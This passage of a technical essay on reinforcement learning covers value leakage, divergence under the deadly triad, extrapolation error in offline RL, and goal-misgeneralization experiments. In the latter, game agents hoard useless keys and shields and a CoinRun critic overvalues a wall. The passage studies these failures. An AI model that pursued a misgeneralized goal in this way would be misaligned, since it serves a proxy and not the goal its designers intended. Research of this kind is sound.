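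In the extreme case, called aliasing, two states have identical features and the learner cannot tell them apart. Their gradients are equal, so every update at one state is also an update at the other. Suppose the agent sees only what it holds and not the room around it. If 75% of its visits with a key are to rooms with a locked chest worth 1, and the rest are to rooms where the key is useless, Monte Carlo settles at 0.75 for both, and further training cannot separate them. TD also passes part of the 0.75 back to the states that lead to the useless key.

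In Penedones and colleagues' simulated room, the points on either side of the wall are only nearly aliased. Their coordinates differ, so a larger network with more data near the wall could learn the jump in value between them. A network can tell fully aliased states apart only with new information, such as a view of the chest or a memory of having opened it.

### Baird's example: values that grow without limit

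Besides leaking value between states, shared weights and bootstrapping can make the estimates grow without bound, as in a small problem that Baird (1995) constructed in *Residual Algorithms*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version with six states arranged in a star. The five outer states lead to the centre, and the centre leads back to itself. The reward is always 0, so every true value is 0.

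The estimate for outer state i is θ₀ + 2θᵢ, where all states share the weight θ₀ and only state i uses θᵢ. The estimate for the centre is 2θ₀ + θ₆. Setting every weight to 0 makes every estimate correct. Suppose instead that θ₀ starts at 1 and the other weights at 0, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The outer estimates are then 1 and the centre's is 2, so the target for each outer state is 1.98 and the error is 0.98.

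Suppose we now update all six states once from these starting estimates. The five outer updates all raise θ₀, and the centre's update lowers it only slightly, because the centre is already close to its target of 1.98. The outer estimates rise to 1.88, but the centre's estimate rises to 2.97 because it includes θ₀ twice. The new target for the outer states is 2.94, so their error has grown from 0.98 to 1.06. As the updates continue, the weights grow without bound.

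This depends on updating every state equally often. An agent that followed these transitions would leave the outer states at once and spend its time at the centre, where each update lowers the estimate. Training on data that a different policy produced is called off-policy learning. Estimates can diverge when off-policy learning is combined with bootstrapping and function approximation, a combination Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the "deadly triad". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of the three can be combined without the estimates diverging. The two-room experiment used no off-policy data, and its estimates settled, but on wrong values.

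Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, can diverge even when its features distinguish every state and can represent the right values exactly. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) shows this with a version of Baird's example that has seven states and two actions. Its 14 features can represent any set of values for the 14 state-action pairs.

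Baird's problem uses a linear learner, and neural networks seem to handle it better. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), networks converged when trained on it, and so did the linear learner once it had layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input.

Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to learn the values of actions, combines all three parts of the triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits its practical success to experience replay, which trains the network on stored past steps, and to target networks, which are separate copies of the network used to compute targets. These techniques made learning stable enough in practice but didn't remove the risk of instability.

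### Why deep networks may spread value less than this suggests

The two rooms have only two input numbers, and the star has seven weights. Larger networks trained with TD on images often generalize very little between states.

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Emmanuel Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup trained networks on three Atari games, with ten runs each. After an update at one moment of play, they measured how much the TD error fell at moments up to 30 steps before and after it. When a network learned by regression from the values of an already trained agent, an update also reduced the error at nearby moments, especially those within ten steps. With Q-learning, these reductions were less than a tenth as large and faded faster. With some training algorithms, the error at nearby moments rose slightly.

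Less bootstrapping reversed part of this. In the TD(λ) method, a higher λ makes the target rely more on actual rewards and less on estimates. The closer λ was to 1, the more alike the gradients at neighbouring moments were.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that inconsistent errors are part of the cause. Suppose the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, with no rewards and no discounting. The errors alternate between +1 and −1. If the network generalizes strongly between these states, any update moves all six estimates the same way, which is wrong for half of them. If the estimates were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, all the errors would be +1 and one update would help everywhere. In their runs on the game MsPacman, agents with both strong interference and frequent sign changes in the errors scored much worse.

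But their Atari measure tracks whether an update reduces the error elsewhere, not how much it changes the value. A small gain could mean that the update hardly changed the neighbour's value, or that it did change it but in the wrong direction about half the time. The size of the change matters more for whether a means keeps its value where it is useless.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this spreading directly. They sampled steps from an agent's stored experience, made one update for each, and recorded how every estimate in the sample changed, giving a square grid of numbers. For a lookup table, only the diagonal is filled and the grid has full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. For a function with a single weight, all rows are multiples of one another and the rank is 1. They call the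 rank, ignoring negligible components, the update rank.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank started low and rose strongly within the first five million frames. The trained networks generalized less between states than networks with random weights, and their grids looked much like those of a table. Agents trained without reward kept a low update rank, much like the pigeons that heard a constant tone and had no reason to respond to its pitch.

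Lyle and colleagues attribute the rise to the order in which TD corrects errors. The error in a table of values can be split into patterns over the states. TD removes each pattern at a rate of 1 − γλ, where λ here is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well the pattern persists from one step to the next. A constant error has λ = 1, and an error that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99, the rates are 0.01 and 1.99, so TD removes the sign-flipping error about 200 times as fast as the constant one. Monte Carlo removes both at the same rate.

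On this account, a network trained with TD has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states early on, and learns to keep those states separate. It learns the broad shape of the value function, which would help it generalize, only later. TD is also slow to correct an error that is the same in every state, which is why a false value spread evenly over a closed room takes so long to fade.

### Networks that learn a policy directly

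Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions, raising them for actions that led to good returns. Many also train a value network, which helps judge actions but doesn't choose them. Lyle and colleagues compared policy and value training on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. One algorithm, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. Early in training, its value network had a higher update rank than its policy network in every game, but some policy networks later overtook it.

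The contrast is therefore clearest early on, and the older measurements add little support for it. Bengio and colleagues also trained policy-gradient agents to uncover an image piece by piece and name what it shows. They found mostly weak correlations between interference and the generalization gap, the difference in performance between familiar and new images. For value-based agents with enough data, lower interference went with a larger gap.

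When a policy network generalizes widely, a tendency to act spreads to new situations. An agent that learned to pick up keys this way might pick them up in a room of open chests without estimating that they have any value. Correction also works differently, because training does little to discourage picking up a useless key if doing so doesn't lower the return.

Low interference weakens the case for value spreading freely between states in deep TD learning, but value could still spread between particular states that the network confuses. Update rank is measured over the whole sample, so it can be high even when the network confuses two states. If a network separates 98 of 100 states perfectly but cannot tell the other two apart, its rank is still 99. Those two could be the state where the key is useful and the state where it is useless.

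Low interference also doesn't stop an error from spreading by bootstrapping. In the one-dimensional chain, every state except the one at the wall had its own entry, as in a table, and 64% of the error still remained after ten steps. Table-like learning reduces the number of places where such errors can start, but not how far they spread.

It also has a drawback, which Lyle and colleagues demonstrated by training a fresh network to copy the choices of a finished policy-gradient agent, a procedure called distillation. The copy, trained without TD targets, did significantly better than the original on new levels in five ProcGen games, including *bigfish* and *climber*. In Atari, distilled networks were also more consistent when the researchers added noise to the picture. These experiments did not test whether the copies pursued things that had no use in the new levels.

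## Learning from a fixed dataset: high values for actions never tried

In the simulated room, the network had data from both sides of the wall, and the errors began where it fitted those data badly. A network can also give a high value to an action that is missing from its data. This is a constant problem in offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try anything itself. The approach appeals to people who work on robots or medicine, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

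In principle, Q-learning can learn from anybody's records. Its target for an action a in state s is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the next state s′. Nothing in the target depends on what the agent that made the record did next. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested whether this works in practice with neural networks.

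### A robot that learns from another robot's records

The main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward without falling. The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains a critic network to estimate the value of each action and an actor network to produce the actions with the highest estimated values. It needs the actor because the forces at the robot's joints vary continuously, so the program can't check every action to find the one with the highest value.

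Fujimoto and colleagues used one DDPG agent to gather data and trained a second agent on that data without letting it act during training. They prepared the data in three ways.

| Dataset | How they gathered it | Return of the second agent | Its value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of an agent's training, with heavy random noise on its actions for variety | Well below the first agent's | Highly unstable |
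| Concurrent | Both agents trained side by side on the same 1 million steps, but only one acted | Below the first agent's in every trial | Divergent, while the first agent's stayed stable |
| Imitation | 1 million steps from a fully trained expert | Failed to learn | Rapidly divergent |

The concurrent result is the most surprising because the two agents used the same algorithm on the same data, and differed only in their random starting weights and in which of them chose the actions. In the imitation test, the second agent trained only on good behaviour, but it soon began to act differently from the expert because its critic gave high values to actions that the expert never took.

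*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives returns for similar tests on a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100. The standard agent is SAC, which is related to DDPG. The last column shows results for a remedy discussed below.

| Data | Standard agent | Copying the recorded actions | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
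| Half-cheetah robot, random actions | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

With expert data, the standard agent did no better than acting at random. Its best result in this table came from random data, which cover many more actions than expert data. On data from a partly trained Hopper agent, two critics trained together overestimated the policy's value by about 26 trillion, even though only the lower of their two estimates was used.

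### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. The simplest is that the dataset lacks an action. The network then estimates that action's value from what it learned about other actions, and the estimate may be arbitrarily wrong.

Model bias arises when outcomes are partly random and the dataset contains too few of them. Suppose a chest opens on half of all attempts, and the dataset contains one attempt, which succeeded. The learner will value an attempt at 1, although the true value is 0.5. If outcomes are not random, one example of each step is enough.

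Training mismatch can occur even when the dataset contains every action, because training weights each action by how often it appears. Suppose walking is worth 1 and jumping 0, and the dataset has 99 walks for every jump. If the network can't distinguish the two actions, it assigns both a value of 0.99, as with aliased states. That value is nearly right for the agent that generated the data, but for a new policy that always jumps, the network will predict 0.99 when the true value is 0.

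Fujimoto and colleagues worked out the exact effect of missing data when Q-learning stores its values in a table instead of a network. They proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best values for a slightly different world, in which any unrecorded action ends the episode at once and gives a reward equal to its initial table entry. If every entry starts at 5, every unrecorded action keeps a value of 5 throughout training. In a network, nobody chooses the values of unrecorded actions, and they change during training.

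### Why the errors turn into high values

Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over the estimates favors overestimated actions, which biases the result upward. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of each estimate is 0, but the expected value of the largest is about 1.54. With 100 actions, it is about 2.51.

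Bootstrapping then accumulates the bias. Suppose that all ten actions lead to the same next state, which offers ten such actions in turn, and so on without end. There is no reward anywhere. If M is the expected largest estimate and fresh errors enter at every backup (each round of updating the estimates from the next state's), then each backup changes M to

γM + 1.54

With γ = 0.99, M is 1.54 after one backup, 14.7 after ten and about 98 after a hundred. It rises towards 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154, even though every true value is zero. With γ = 0.9 the limit is 15.4. If errors entered only once, each later backup would shrink them, and after a hundred of them 0.56 would remain.

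Errors keep entering in the offline case because shared weights tie the unrecorded actions to the recorded ones. Take a state that always leads back to itself, with one recorded action whose estimate is q and no reward. Suppose that the network's best unrecorded action always comes out a little higher, at q + δ. Training moves q to its target, so it settles where

q = γ(q + δ), which gives q = γδ/(1 − γ)

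With γ = 0.99, that is 99δ, so a gap of 0.1 produces a false value of 9.9. The estimate then fits every recorded step perfectly, so the training error does not show the problem. If the estimate for the unrecorded action rises by 1.02 for each rise of 1 in q, the estimates grow without limit, as in Baird's example. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a vicious loop and proves that training by gradient descent can diverge this way. The error also spreads back to earlier states, as in leakage propagation.

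### What acting in the world corrects

An agent that can act would try the overvalued action and correct the estimate, as with the key in the room of open chests. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors may even help this agent by leading it to explore where it has little experience. An agent with a fixed dataset never takes the action, so it never gets the result that would correct the estimate. More data of the same kind may not help, since Kumar and colleagues found high estimates for unrecorded actions even with a million samples.

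Inflated values are only part of the explanation for bad behaviour. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent test on 57 Atari games, with an active and a passive agent learning from the same stream of data. The passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average, but the passive network's estimates were strongly inflated in only about 12 of the games.

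Ostrovski and colleagues then gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets. This removed the overestimation, but on the four games they studied closely, the passive agent still failed to learn well in all but the easiest. In another version, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the data the original went on producing. The copy started out playing just as well but quickly got worse, even when it learned only to predict the returns that followed the recorded actions, with no maximum and no bootstrapping. Its value estimates were accurate for the usual actions but poor for rare ones, and overestimating a few rare actions was enough to ruin its play.

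In these games, the error came mainly from a flexible network and data that covered too few actions, and bootstrapping amplified it. The gap shrank substantially when the passive agent got 10 to 20% of its data from its own play, and it vanished at 50%. Wider networks also narrowed the gap on simple control tasks.

A fixed dataset does not always cause this failure. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on only 5,000 random steps from two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. Random actions can cover most of a small task but rarely most of a large one.

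### Remedies and what they give up

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the agent's actions close to those in the dataset. They train a network to generate actions like those recorded in a given state. This network proposes ten actions, a second network adjusts each by at most a set amount Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. With a single proposal and Φ set to 0, BCQ imitates the recorded actions, and with very many proposals and a large Φ, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

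BCQ matched or beat the agent that gathered the data in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. It did much better than that agent when the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, performance dropped and the estimates became less stable. However, BCQ can't discover a good action that is far from anything in the dataset.

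Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the agent free to choose but lowers the estimates of actions that it favours and the data rarely contain. In each state, let β(a) be the share of the data that took action a, μ(a) the probability that the current policy takes it, and y(a) the usual training target. In a table, the method minimizes

α Σ [μ(a) − β(a)] Q(a) + ½ Σ β(a) [Q(a) − y(a)]²

where α here sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

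Q(a) = y(a) − α [μ(a)/β(a) − 1]

Suppose 95% of the recorded actions are A and 5% are B, while the policy takes each half the time, and α = 0.1. Then B's estimate falls by 0.9 and A's rises by 0.05, so the policy's average value falls by about 0.43. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the data as an anchor, because the squared error keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets while the penalty lowers the values of the others.

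On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL underestimated the policy's true value by 7 to 43. A method that only kept the policy near the data overestimated it on all three, by as much as 1,399. But CQL lowers the values of good untried actions along with bad ones, and it measures distance from the behaviour that produced the data, even if that behaviour was poor. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance on two robot tasks fell as the share of random steps in the data grew.

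Gulcehre and colleagues drop the maximum during training and instead estimate the value of the behaviour that produced the data. The agent chooses the highest-rated action only when it is deployed. Because that choice still depends on extrapolation, they also train the network to rank recorded actions from successful episodes above other actions. The method limits how far errors can build up, but a single round of improvement can't guarantee the best policy.

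More recent work allows some extrapolation beyond the recorded actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called DMG, which mixes recorded actions with slightly unfamiliar ones in its targets, and reports evidence that limited extrapolation can help. The method in *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) favours changes in directions that the data support. If a robot in the data always moves two joints together, for example, the data support moving both a little further but not moving one alone. The method does about as well as, or better than, its competitors on standard robot tasks. It assumes that the recorded actions in each state lie close to a smooth surface with few dimensions, which may not hold for messier data. Kim and Lee also warn that the theoretical bound on extrapolation error for methods like BCQ grows with 1/(1 − γ)². That factor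 is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantees are weak for long tasks.

*SMAC* (2026) addresses agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue training in the world, where experience can correct the remaining errors.

These remedies can also create preferences. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. Agents trained on the altered datasets often still behaved well, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. In a small grid world, for example, the true reward was +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recordings stopped early when the agent touched lava, and the longest recordings reached the key. A cautious learner that penalized rarely recorded actions therefore went to the key whatever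 the reward labels were, because doing so kept it within the data. The key was the goal here rather than a means, but an observer would wrongly conclude that reward had taught the agent to value it.

### Unfamiliar things and formerly useful things

We can call the false value in the worked examples spurious, because it came from neither a reward nor a means. Generalized value, by contrast, is learned where a thing is useful and then applied where it isn't. An agent pursues unfamiliar things because of spurious value and formerly useful things because of generalized value.

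An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can give a false value to an action in a state where it was never tried, by generalizing from a state where the action earned a reward. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a world with two states in which one action, here called pushing, earns 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. The dataset shows only the best behaviour, which is to push in the first state and wait in the second. An older method that averages over similar recorded states has one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing gets 5.26 and waiting gets 4.74, so the agent pushes in both states.

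In Hopper, some of the inflated values may have generalized from movements that did help the robot move forward. Fujimoto and colleagues did not vary the rewards to test this, so we can't be sure how much of the inflation came from such movements.

Suppose an agent that learned from recordings of the key game enters a room with no locked chest and walks past a coin to pick up a key. It may have carried over the key's value from rooms with chests. Or the recordings may never have shown anyone picking up a key in such a room, and the network may have happened to give that action a high value estimate. The agent's behavior can look the same in either case.

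The experimenter can tell these apart by changing the recordings and training again from new random weights. One such change is to add a lamp that appears as often as the key but never opens anything.

| Change to the recordings | If the value is generalized | If the value is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp opens the chests instead of the key | The agent now goes for the lamp | No consistent switch to the lamp |
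| Every reward becomes 0 | The pursuit stops | The pursuit can continue |
| The key opens chests in more kinds of room | The pursuit of the key gets stronger | No consistent increase |

Swapping the key and lamp is the most informative test, because it changes which object was useful while keeping the amount of data on each the same. It needs many runs, since a spurious value varies with the starting weights. If the key's generalized value is 0.5 and each object's estimate also has a random error with standard deviation 1, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 1.41 per run. The average difference would reach twice its standard error after about 32 runs. The test should also use an ordinary learner, with no penalty for leaving the data. Otherwise the agent might go for the key because the recorded behavior did, as in Li and colleagues' grid world.

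## Game agents that collect useless keys and shields

Two experiments with simple games come closest to showing an agent that seeks a means it no longer needs. One game has keys that open chests, and the other has shields that stop monsters. The designers gave no reward for having either object, so the agents had to learn the value of keys and shields from what they led to. The agents also gave up time or reward to get the useless objects, which the pigeons and monkeys never had to do.

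### More keys than chests

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) built the first game from an idea by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and the key appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while it holds a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward only when it opens a chest.

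The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules were the same in both.

Another key is useful only if the agent holds fewer keys than there are locked chests left. Opening a chest lowers both numbers by one, so this is the same as the agent having picked up fewer keys in total than the level had chests at the start. In a training level with 3 keys and 6 chests, every key is useful because there are fewer keys than chests. In a test level with 6 keys and 3 chests, only the first three keys the agent picks up are useful.

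No training level contained a useless key, so the agent, like the pigeons with the constant tone, had no reason to learn to compare the two numbers.

Koch and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes and then ran it on the test levels. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the key icons in its inventory and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving the remaining chests locked.

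Published measurements of this behaviour are limited. Koch and colleagues give one curve for this game, the average return over training, which was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. They don't report how many spare keys the agent took or how often it chased the icons. Return is a poor measure of hoarding because an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still gets its full reward, only later. The low return could come from episodes that ran out of time, from chests the agent ignored, or from test levels that had fewer chests to open than the training levels had keys. The evidence for hoarding is what the group saw when they watched the agent play.

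Keys were scarce in the training levels and chests were plentiful, so the agent's score depended mainly on how quickly it found the next key. This probably did more to make the agent pursue keys than the cause Koch and colleagues suggest, which is that rewards for opening chests are sparser than keys. Their explanation is plausible early in training, when an unskilled agent picks up some keys that it never uses. But every opened chest uses up a key, and a competent agent would waste hardly any keys in the training levels, so it would open chests about as often as it collected keys.

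The agent also had little incentive to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour on the way to a chest lowered the chest's discounted value by only about 5%.

### The critic and the actor

We would have to look at the agent's value estimates to know whether value generalized to the spare keys. The agent learned with PPO, which trains an actor and a critic as two outputs of one shared image network. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates the value of the current state. The agent uses that estimate only in training.

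The settings suggest that the critic played a large part in training the actor to fetch keys. PPO usually credits an action with the TD errors from that step and all later steps, discounted by a factor of γλ per step. Here λ was 0.95, so γλ was about 0.949. Suppose the agent picks up a key 50 steps before it opens a chest worth 1. If the critic's estimates are still 0 everywhere, the only TD error occurs at the chest, and the pickup is credited with 0.949⁵⁰ of it, or about 0.07. If the critic has instead learned that the state is worth 0.4 before the pickup and 0.8 after it, the pickup gets a credit of about 0.4 long before any chest opens.

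The actor probably learned to fetch distant keys because the critic had cached their instrumental value. The group did not measure this. It is an inference from how the algorithm works, and it applies only to the training levels, where the keys were useful.

In a later version of the paper, Koch and colleagues did examine a critic, but in a different game. In CoinRun, the agent runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training always lies at the end of the level. They tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

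They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stayed there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A single training run had therefore given the critic a false preference for the wall and the actor a false preference for moving right.

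The wall doesn't help the agent get the coin, so the CoinRun critic overvalued a landmark rather than a means. Still, the result means we can't infer a critic's estimates from what the actor does, and Koch and colleagues don't report the critic's estimates for keys and chests. The critic may have overvalued the spare keys, or it may have valued them correctly while the actor went for them anyway.

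### Shields after the monsters are gone

Researchers at DeepMind ran the shield experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the title's term to cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of 1. Running into a monster gives a reward of −1, unless the agent holds a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice on each turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The agent can hold up to ten shields, although five are enough to destroy all the monsters. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

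Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents from different random starting weights, dropped the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes.

| Length of training episodes | Monsters during training | Behaviour in 200-step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | Almost always present | More shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents |
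| 100 steps | Sometimes all gone | Almost the same as the 200-step agents |
| 200 steps | Sometimes all gone | Shields at about a random agent's rate once the monsters are gone |

In the tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps. The agents trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still collected some apples, and their behaviour lay between that of the 200-step agents and that of an agent that always prefers shields.

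Too little training can't explain this, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps (120 million episodes for the 25-step agents), and by then its performance had stopped changing. The feedback was also correct throughout, since agents got a reward for every apple and never for a shield. But in a grid with monsters, an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when there are monsters, so training hardly favored one over the other.

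The shield game is better evidence than the key game in three ways. First, the shields were plainly useless because no monsters were left, whereas in the key game at least one locked chest remained while the agent gathered its spare keys. Second, the random agent gives a baseline for how many shields an agent picks up by accident. Third, the agents collected fewer apples, which is a measurable loss.

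The result also probably isn't the spurious value found in offline learning, because that varies with the starting weights and should largely cancel out in an average over eight runs.

The 100-step agents are the most useful for working out what corrects the error. Longer episodes might have diluted the value of shields with useless cases, or the network might have learned to tell the two contexts apart. A simple learner that adds up separate weights for "shield within reach" and "monsters present" illustrates dilution. Suppose a shield is worth 1 with monsters and 0 without. If the two features vary independently, the best-fitting weight on the shield equals the share of training time in which monsters are present. If monsters last 40 steps, for example, that share is 1 for episodes of 25 steps, 0.4 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200 steps.

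This learner would still be drawn to shields in an empty grid after all three kinds of training, though less and less. In the experiment, the 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically and took shields about as often as they would by chance. This is consistent with a network that has learned a feature for the combination of shield and monster. The evidence is indirect, because an apple worth 1 would usually outweigh a weak preference for shields. The policy may also have learned the distinction even if the value estimate did not. Shah and colleagues don't report what their value network estimated.

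Longer episodes also change more than the number of monsters. After step 25, an agent trained on 25-step episodes is in a part of the episode it never reached in training. If its network keeps a memory of earlier steps, as the same group's CoinRun agent did, that memory may be in an unfamiliar state. Starting the 25-step agents in a grid without monsters would separate the two effects, because there would be no monsters even during the first 25 steps.

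### Stored value, habit, goal or miscounting

One explanation of the hoarding is that the cached value of keys and shields carried over to the new levels. The CoinRun result allows another explanation, that the actor learned to walk towards keys and keeps doing so whatever the critic's estimate. This habit would not depend on value at the time of the test, but it may still have come from value during training, as the credit calculation suggests.

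An agent may also value keys only as a means but be wrong about how many it needs. Suppose it has learned that a key is worth fetching as long as a locked chest remains. This is true in every training level, but in a test level it leads the agent to gather spare keys until it opens the last chest. This explains the main observation in the key game at least as well as context-free wanting does. A level with no chests would be a simple test, since such an agent would not collect keys there, but Koch and colleagues don't report running it.

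Miscounting doesn't explain the trips to the inventory, though. The icons there stand for keys the agent already has, and chasing them kept it from the remaining chests. Miscounting doesn't explain the shields well either, because the agent only had to notice that there were no monsters. But an agent that has hardly ever seen a grid without monsters has no evidence that they won't return, so collecting shields might be a reasonable precaution.

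Another explanation is that the agent has acquired a goal that includes keys, but this is hard to test until we say what the goal is. If the goal were to own keys, the agent should avoid chests, because opening one uses up a key, and it should ignore the icons of keys it already owns. The agent in the experiment opened chests and sometimes chased the icons, so this goal fits its behavior badly. A goal of reaching things that look like keys fits better, but it is hard to distinguish from a habit of walking towards them. The agent found its way through mazes it had never seen, which rules out a memorized sequence of moves, but a network trained on 100,000 mazes could do that with or without representing a goal.

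Neither group claims to have found a goal inside the network. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a "behavioral objective" if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does. Shah and colleagues say their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it.

The table lists observations that would help to separate these explanations.

| Observation | What it would help to settle | Keys and chests | Monsters and shields |
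|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's estimate before and after the agent picks up a spare object | Whether value generalized, or only a habit | Not reported | Not reported |
| Behaviour when there is nothing left to use the object on | Whether the agent only miscounts | Not reported | The 25-step agents still collected shields |
| Comparison with a random agent | Whether the agent seeks the object or bumps into it | Not reported | Made |
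| More training for the same agent where the object is useless | How easily the preference fades | Not reported | Not reported |

A simple test in the key game would be to let the agent pick up as many keys as the level has chests, then compare the critic's estimates just before and just after it picks up another. The agent's position should be almost the same in both frames, so a clear rise would mean that the critic had given value to a useless key. A flat estimate would suggest that the hoarding comes from the actor alone. One could also choose moves by the critic's estimate of the state that each one leads to, and see whether this agent also hoards keys.

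Shah and colleagues trained new agents on longer episodes, which shows that varied experience can prevent the preference for shields from forming. They don't report continuing to train the 25-step agents on longer episodes, so we don't know how quickly further training would correct an established preference. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also trained new agents when they rebuilt the key game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Ordinary training kept failing until about 10% of the levels had more keys than chests.

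The critic and the actor might also be corrected at very different speeds. Suppose the key-collecting agent keeps training in levels with spare keys, and its critic raises its estimate by 0.4 when the agent picks up a useless one. The expected chest reward never comes, and the resulting error of −0.4 strongly corrects the critic. Once the critic's estimates are right, only the delay in opening the remaining chests discourages the detour. A 50-step detour lowers the discounted return by about 0.05 per unopened chest, if the agent has time to open them all. The critic's overestimate could therefore disappear well before the agent stops hoarding keys. In the shield game, the actor would get a stronger correction, because an agent that goes for a useless shield often misses an apple.

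## A value function for many goals: the part that does not depend on the goal

The agents that hoarded keys and shields each had one reward function, so whether another key or shield was useful depended only on the level. Other agents pursue different goals at different times. A warehouse robot may take one box to the door and the next to a shelf, and a position that helps with the first job may be useless for the second. For such an agent, the context includes the goal. The designer can give the goal to the value network as an input, so the network has the information needed to distinguish useful positions from useless ones. The network may still assign a high value to some states whatever the goal.

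### One network, many goals

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single network to estimate a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual set-up. Each goal has its own reward function, for example 1 for reaching a certain place and 0 otherwise. Each episode starts with a sampled state and goal, and the agent receives that same goal as an input at every step. The network can learn by bootstrapping, as an ordinary value function does.

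If each goal had its own network, practice on one goal would teach the agent nothing about the others. A shared network can generalize between goals, and Schaul and colleagues report that theirs generalized to goals it had not seen. They factored the observed values into an embedding (a list of numbers) for each state and each goal, then trained the network to produce these embeddings. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the general form, in which a learned function h combines the two embeddings into a value. The simplest way to combine them is an inner product.

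Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022) argue in *Bilinear Value Networks* that that simple form can't represent complicated value functions. They instead compute the value as the inner product of f(s, a), which represents what action a does in state s, and φ(s, g), which represents where to go from s to reach g. Only φ depends on the goal. Their design learned from less data than earlier ones in four of eight tasks with a simulated robot arm and six of eight with a simulated hand.

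### The best estimate that ignores the goal

Suppose a network had to give each state a single number b(s), whatever the goal. The best number in squared error minimizes

E[(V(s, g) − b(s))²]

where E is the average over the goals that training pairs with state s. The derivative with respect to b(s) is −2E[V(s, g) − b(s)], which is zero when

b(s) = E[V(s, g)]

The best goal-independent estimate of a state is therefore its average value over the training goals.

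A goal-conditioned network doesn't have to ignore the goal, but we can always split its target into this average and a remainder:

V(s, g) = b(s) + [V(s, g) − b(s)]

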